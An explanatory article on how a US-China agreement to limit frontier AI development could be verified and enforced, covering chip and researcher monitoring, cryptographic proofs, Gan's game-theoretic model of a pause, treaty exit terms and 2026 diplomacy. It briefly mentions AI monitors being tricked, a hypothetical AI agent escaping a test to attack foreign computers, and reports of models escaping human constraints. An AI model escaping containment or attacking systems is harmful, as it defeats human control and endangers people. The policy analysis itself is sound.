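A breach could be hard to detect by monitoring chips. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these improvements with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power, the amount in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to be sure of a result need more chips, which makes them easier to notice.

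People are easier to watch than servers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Most would probably obey a ban that carried prison sentences. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Even a leaky ban could therefore be worth having. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, and effort fell to 10%, the compute needed for a given ability would shrink each year by a factor of about 1.12, a fall of roughly 10%, instead of by a factor of three:

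3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

A tenfold fall would then take 21 years instead of two. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the remaining tenth might include some of the most capable and determined researchers.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban. They include sting operations, lie detectors (which scientists have not shown to be reliable) and auditors who work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. For companies that inspectors already know about, the most useful methods are automatic. An AI system would read a company's code, or the questions people ask its models, and alert a human only if it found signs of forbidden research. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

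Another check relies on the need for large clusters in large training runs. Researchers who secretly developed a new method on a few hidden chips might then want to use it on a bigger, monitored cluster. Inspectors could review the code for every run there and look for undeclared methods. This would keep the results off the world's most powerful machines, though it would not stop the research.

AI systems could make much of this obsolete by doing the research themselves. A secret project now needs chips and experts, who could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work alone, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban as well.

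Governments could also use the surveillance powers that enforce a ban against political opponents or legitimate scientists. Scher warns that many of the measures would need strong safeguards.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

American and Chinese researchers have begun to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn an agreement's goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check, but inspectors could test a claim that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation, published the paper on 24 November 2026.

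Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The main methods fit these headings roughly as follows:

| Approach | Examples | How ready are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: people examine sites, records and staff | Inspectors, interviews, audits, financial records, informers | Governments could start now |
| Proof: a developer demonstrates that a specific claim is true | Re-running training, cryptographic proofs, signed reports from chips | Usable on a small scale, but not yet for frontier training |
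| Infrastructure: equipment in or around the data centre supplies evidence | Network taps, power meters, location checks | Location checks in about a year; complete systems need several years |

A developer's own reports are the easiest evidence to obtain, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that they do not replace outside checks. Scher considers signed statements from employees cheap but useless against a highly competent cheater.

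*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, gives the most hopeful estimate for the technical methods. It concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Shih and colleagues are more guarded, and say that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

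If a monitoring system takes three years to build and compute requirements fall threefold each year, a dangerous project will need only a twenty-seventh as many chips when the system is ready as it does now. Governments would do better to start with declarations, chip tracking and informers, and add technical methods later, rather than wait for a complete system.

### How much would each side have to reveal?

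Satellites can find a large data centre without exposing anyone's secrets. But large data centres are legal and increasingly common, and whether one breaches the rules depends on what happens inside it. A large hidden data centre is therefore easier to detect than forbidden training at a declared one. To detect that training, inspectors need information that the owner has good reasons to protect, such as the model, the training methods and the customers' data.

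Cryptography offers a partial solution. Lawfare describes how one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result and evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from China's Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

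Such a proof covers only what the two sides agreed to check. It can establish that a declared training run followed the rules, but it provides no information about runs on other machines. To find undeclared runs, members would still need informers and ordinary intelligence work.

How much secrecy a state would give up also depends on what the data centre does. The Oxford researchers say that protected computing on chips such as the H100 already allows checks on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For the most sensitive work, they expect states to have to invest heavily in the security of the data centre and the monitoring equipment. An army that plans operations with AI will worry that a rival's network tap could leak its data. If members exempted military sites for this reason, a government could move a forbidden training run into one.

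Suspicions about a hidden site raise the same problem, because a government that has no secret cluster can prove this only by opening whatever building its rival names. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

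## Would the United States and China make and keep such an agreement?

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its authority, and both countries can veto action by the UN Security Council. Threats to withhold chips might make smaller states comply, but not the United States or China. An agreement between the two would last only as long as each government preferred keeping it to breaking it. Economists and political scientists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

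Rivals have managed this before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles because each could watch the other's launch sites by satellite and build more missiles if the other cheated. Such an agreement needs:

- **Mutual gain.** Both countries are better off with the agreement than without it.
- **Timely detection.** Each finds out about a breach while it can still do something about it.
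- **Credible response.** A country that discovers a breach would really carry out its threat, because responding leaves it better off than doing nothing.

### A leader, a follower and a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns these conditions into a mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that agree to a 36-month pause in making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead. Either could secretly resume development, which Gan calls a breakout.

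The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which is whatever it learns from the leader. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide, because there is a lot to learn, and fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. In a simple version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a steady speed,

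catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research, the ratio is

4.9 × ln 4.9 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 2.0

and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Gan took both of these times from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, and worked backwards to find how much diffusion they imply. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

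The 12 months shrink during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks out in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start. The leader is still just as far ahead, but the follower needs only 5.74 months to catch up. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme.

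### What is monitoring worth?

Gan gives each outcome a value for the country concerned:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

The values come from assumed stakes. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks away. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For example,

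both pause: (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

both race: (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, but without monitoring each would do better still by cheating. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. A country that cheats and is unlucky therefore ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery within the response window reaches

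(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

That requires little of inspectors, but at this level a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Governments that feared a single breakout would want better odds. In this model, however, each country would lose about 5.2 by raising the chance of discovery to 90%, even at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what it gains.

Bare deterrence is affordable at first. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to be able to find a breakout sooner, which costs more:

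| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The two countries will cooperate only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. The cost reaches that limit, 1.5, when the response window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

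### Which assumptions matter most?

Gan chose the values and costs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Assumption | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
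| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing human scientists | 19.1 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the model would stop at month 31.8 because the planned pause would then end before the follower could catch up. Monitoring cost and compute growth change the date most among the physical and strategic inputs that Gan varied one at a time. Cheaper inspection methods could therefore determine whether an agreement is possible.

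What governments believe about the danger matters just as much. Suppose that they think every chance of catastrophe is half as large: 5%, 10% and 20%. Gan's formulas then give

both pause: 0.95 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.65

both race: 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.60

unanswered breakout: 0.9 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.70

The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.05, while the prize for successful cheating grows. The critical window, which is the cost of monitoring (27 in Gan's units) times the logarithm of the temptation, divided by the gain, becomes

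27 × ln((3.70 − 1.60) ÷ 1.05) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 17.8 months.

The country that is behind can catch up in 12 months, so the agreement could not start. A government that doubts AI is dangerous also has little reason to pay for inspectors.

Extreme danger can also make cheating harder to deter. If a race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, as in the scenario behind Gan's model, a country that discovered a breakout would rather let its rival go ahead than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. In the model, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation could then last only until month 10.4.

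The follower in the main example is also much weaker than China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which under Gan's assumptions takes only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. If both countries devoted the same share to research and used it equally well, China's own research would run at

√(1/7) ≈ 38%

of the American speed. Gan tested followers at 27% and 42%, and cooperation lasted until month 8.0 with the first and month 2.5 with the second. A seventh may overstate what Chinese developers can do, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but the original example is probably too optimistic about how long an agreement with China could last. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with it could not start at the original monitoring cost, though it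 could at half that cost.

The model accounts for the resources that inspections use but not for the secrets that inspectors might learn, which may worry governments more. In the model, every alarm is also true and public, whereas real intelligence about a hidden data centre would be uncertain and open to dispute. Even when all the conditions hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too.

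Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore help this follower only if its temporary lead brought some lasting advantage, perhaps by letting it disable the leader's computers.

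### How would the agreement end?

Countries are more willing to accept limits if they know how they can leave them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. These terms mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave early, and none set conditions for declaring the treaty's purpose achieved.

Many arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure. A member can also stop cooperating without leaving. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American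 and Russian nuclear forces, before the treaty expired.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a treaty limiting training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

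Finke based the notice period on the danger that a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider's site was ready. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A notice period gives no warning of secret cheating, because a country that cheats does not announce it.

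A fixed end date also encourages developers to prepare for the limit to expire. They could buy chips, plan training runs and lobby against renewal, which would make a race more likely as the date approached. Finke accepts this risk because nobody can yet say precisely what level of safety would justify lifting the limit.

### A pause of five years

Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in 2026, relies on a pause of the same length. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, once AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make its research transparent. Training would take place only in audited clusters.

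Gan's equations suggest that compute growth would make a pause this long very hard to sustain. On the model's scale of capability, the follower starts 0.058 behind and its own research initially closes about 0.0016 a month. After five years its research capacity would be 2^5 = 32 times as large:

0.0016 × 32 ≈ 0.051 a month

0.058 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 1.1 months

This rough calculation leaves out diffusion and a small difference in research productivity, which nearly cancel out. The leader would have about a month to discover the breakout and respond.

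The result is not a forecast for Plan A, which would begin its pause with far more capable AI. It also assumes that each country's compute grows about a thousandfold in five years. Governments could prevent that growth by limiting chip production, for example through the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. If total compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. A long pause on training therefore also needs either a limit on new chips or monitoring that improves fast enough to make up for them.

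### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI is at a much earlier stage than these proposals. When President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

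During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily, 2026) lists both steps and gives November as the date of the next exchange. The White House announced the same steps but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government accepted any limit on what its developers may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

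On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

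The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent developed in one country escaped from a test and attacked computers in the other, a quick call might keep the victim from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act of war. Either government could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre before abandoning an agreement. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Each government would also have to report its own developers' failures, which it may prefer to hide.

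Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. By his account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part.

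This agreement goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement is a statement of principle, not a binding limit. It does not define a major operation or say whether an officer who approves an AI system's choice in two seconds counts as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work in practice. Checking compliance would be harder than with a limit on training compute, because inspectors would have to see inside military command systems.

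These meetings have not yet produced the monitoring or the agreed response that a self-enforcing limit needs, but they give officials some practice in talking about AI before a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough in September but quoted a Chinese analyst who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last.

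### Are export controls a bargaining asset?

American chip controls could help bring China into an agreement because they give the United States something to offer. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found that Beijing wanted to avoid new export controls and tariffs while it dealt with economic problems at home. An American president could relax controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, and restore them if it stopped.

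The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the source of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of trade and finance often depend on a few central points, and a government with authority over one of them can learn what passes through it or cut a rival off. Nvidia and ASML are two such points in the chip supply chain.

China also controls a key point in the supply chain, as the leading supplier of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. That autumn it promised to "effectively eliminate" these controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States in turn suspended for a year its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

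The exchange shows that governments can trade one export control for another, but also that a loosely worded promise is hard to enforce. ABC News reported that, almost a year later, the White House was still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

The opposite view is that controls make an agreement less likely. Chinese leaders see them as evidence that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they may suspect that an American safety proposal has the same purpose. Controls also strengthen China's push for self-reliance, and American chips become a weaker incentive as China needs them less.

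The H200 gives this view some support. According to Stan, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of these chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. Together, that many chips would have more computing power than smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025. But hardly any arrived, because Chinese customs blocked them. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind".

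China may have refused the H200 because it is holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, so the United States may still have something to offer. But access to second-rate chips is clearly not enough to secure Chinese cooperation, and the Blackwell ban in the defence bill would make it harder for the United States to offer better ones.

Gan's model provides arguments for both sides. Hardware restrictions slow the follower's research and give the leader longer to respond:

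| Measure against the follower | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion from the leader is half as fast | 14.9 |

Slowing diffusion, for example by protecting research secrets or preventing distillation, has the largest effect in these tests, though the measures tested may not be equally hard to achieve. But controls could change what each country expects from a race. If the leader would win 55% of control over the future instead of 50%, cooperation can last only until month 10.8. A pause would preserve an unequal balance, so the follower would gain less from keeping it and be more tempted to break out. If the leader's share were 45%, cooperation could last until month 25.7.

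Export controls are therefore more useful for an agreement if China can expect them to be eased in return for its restraint. Controls meant to preserve the American lead indefinitely are hard to use as an incentive, because China would remain cut off even if it showed restraint. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the administration would not give up much of that lead.

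### Who wants to slow down?

Some of the strongest calls for restraint come from American AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

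Gan tested a rule similar to this waiting period, under which developers may use only an older model for research. The rule cut the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but when a rival kept racing, the combined risk from both countries rose from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival catches up then, having done less safety research. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they illustrate why a domestic slowdown might be safer if China accepted similar rules.

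David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation for their own benefit, such as by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei's company might benefit from costly rules, but that does not settle whether the dangers are real. Sacks's objection matters for diplomacy because the United States can hardly ask China to accept limits that Washington refuses to impose on American developers. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

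Chinese official texts describe the danger as serious but express suspicion of American proposals. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But in September, according to Stan, Beijing had called the American industry's slowdown proposal fearmongering.

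A Chinese official can believe that advanced AI might escape human control and still object to a slowdown that American companies designed and that would leave them ahead. China would have more reason to accept a slowdown if it gained access to better chips, shared in the safety research and had an equal say in when development resumed.
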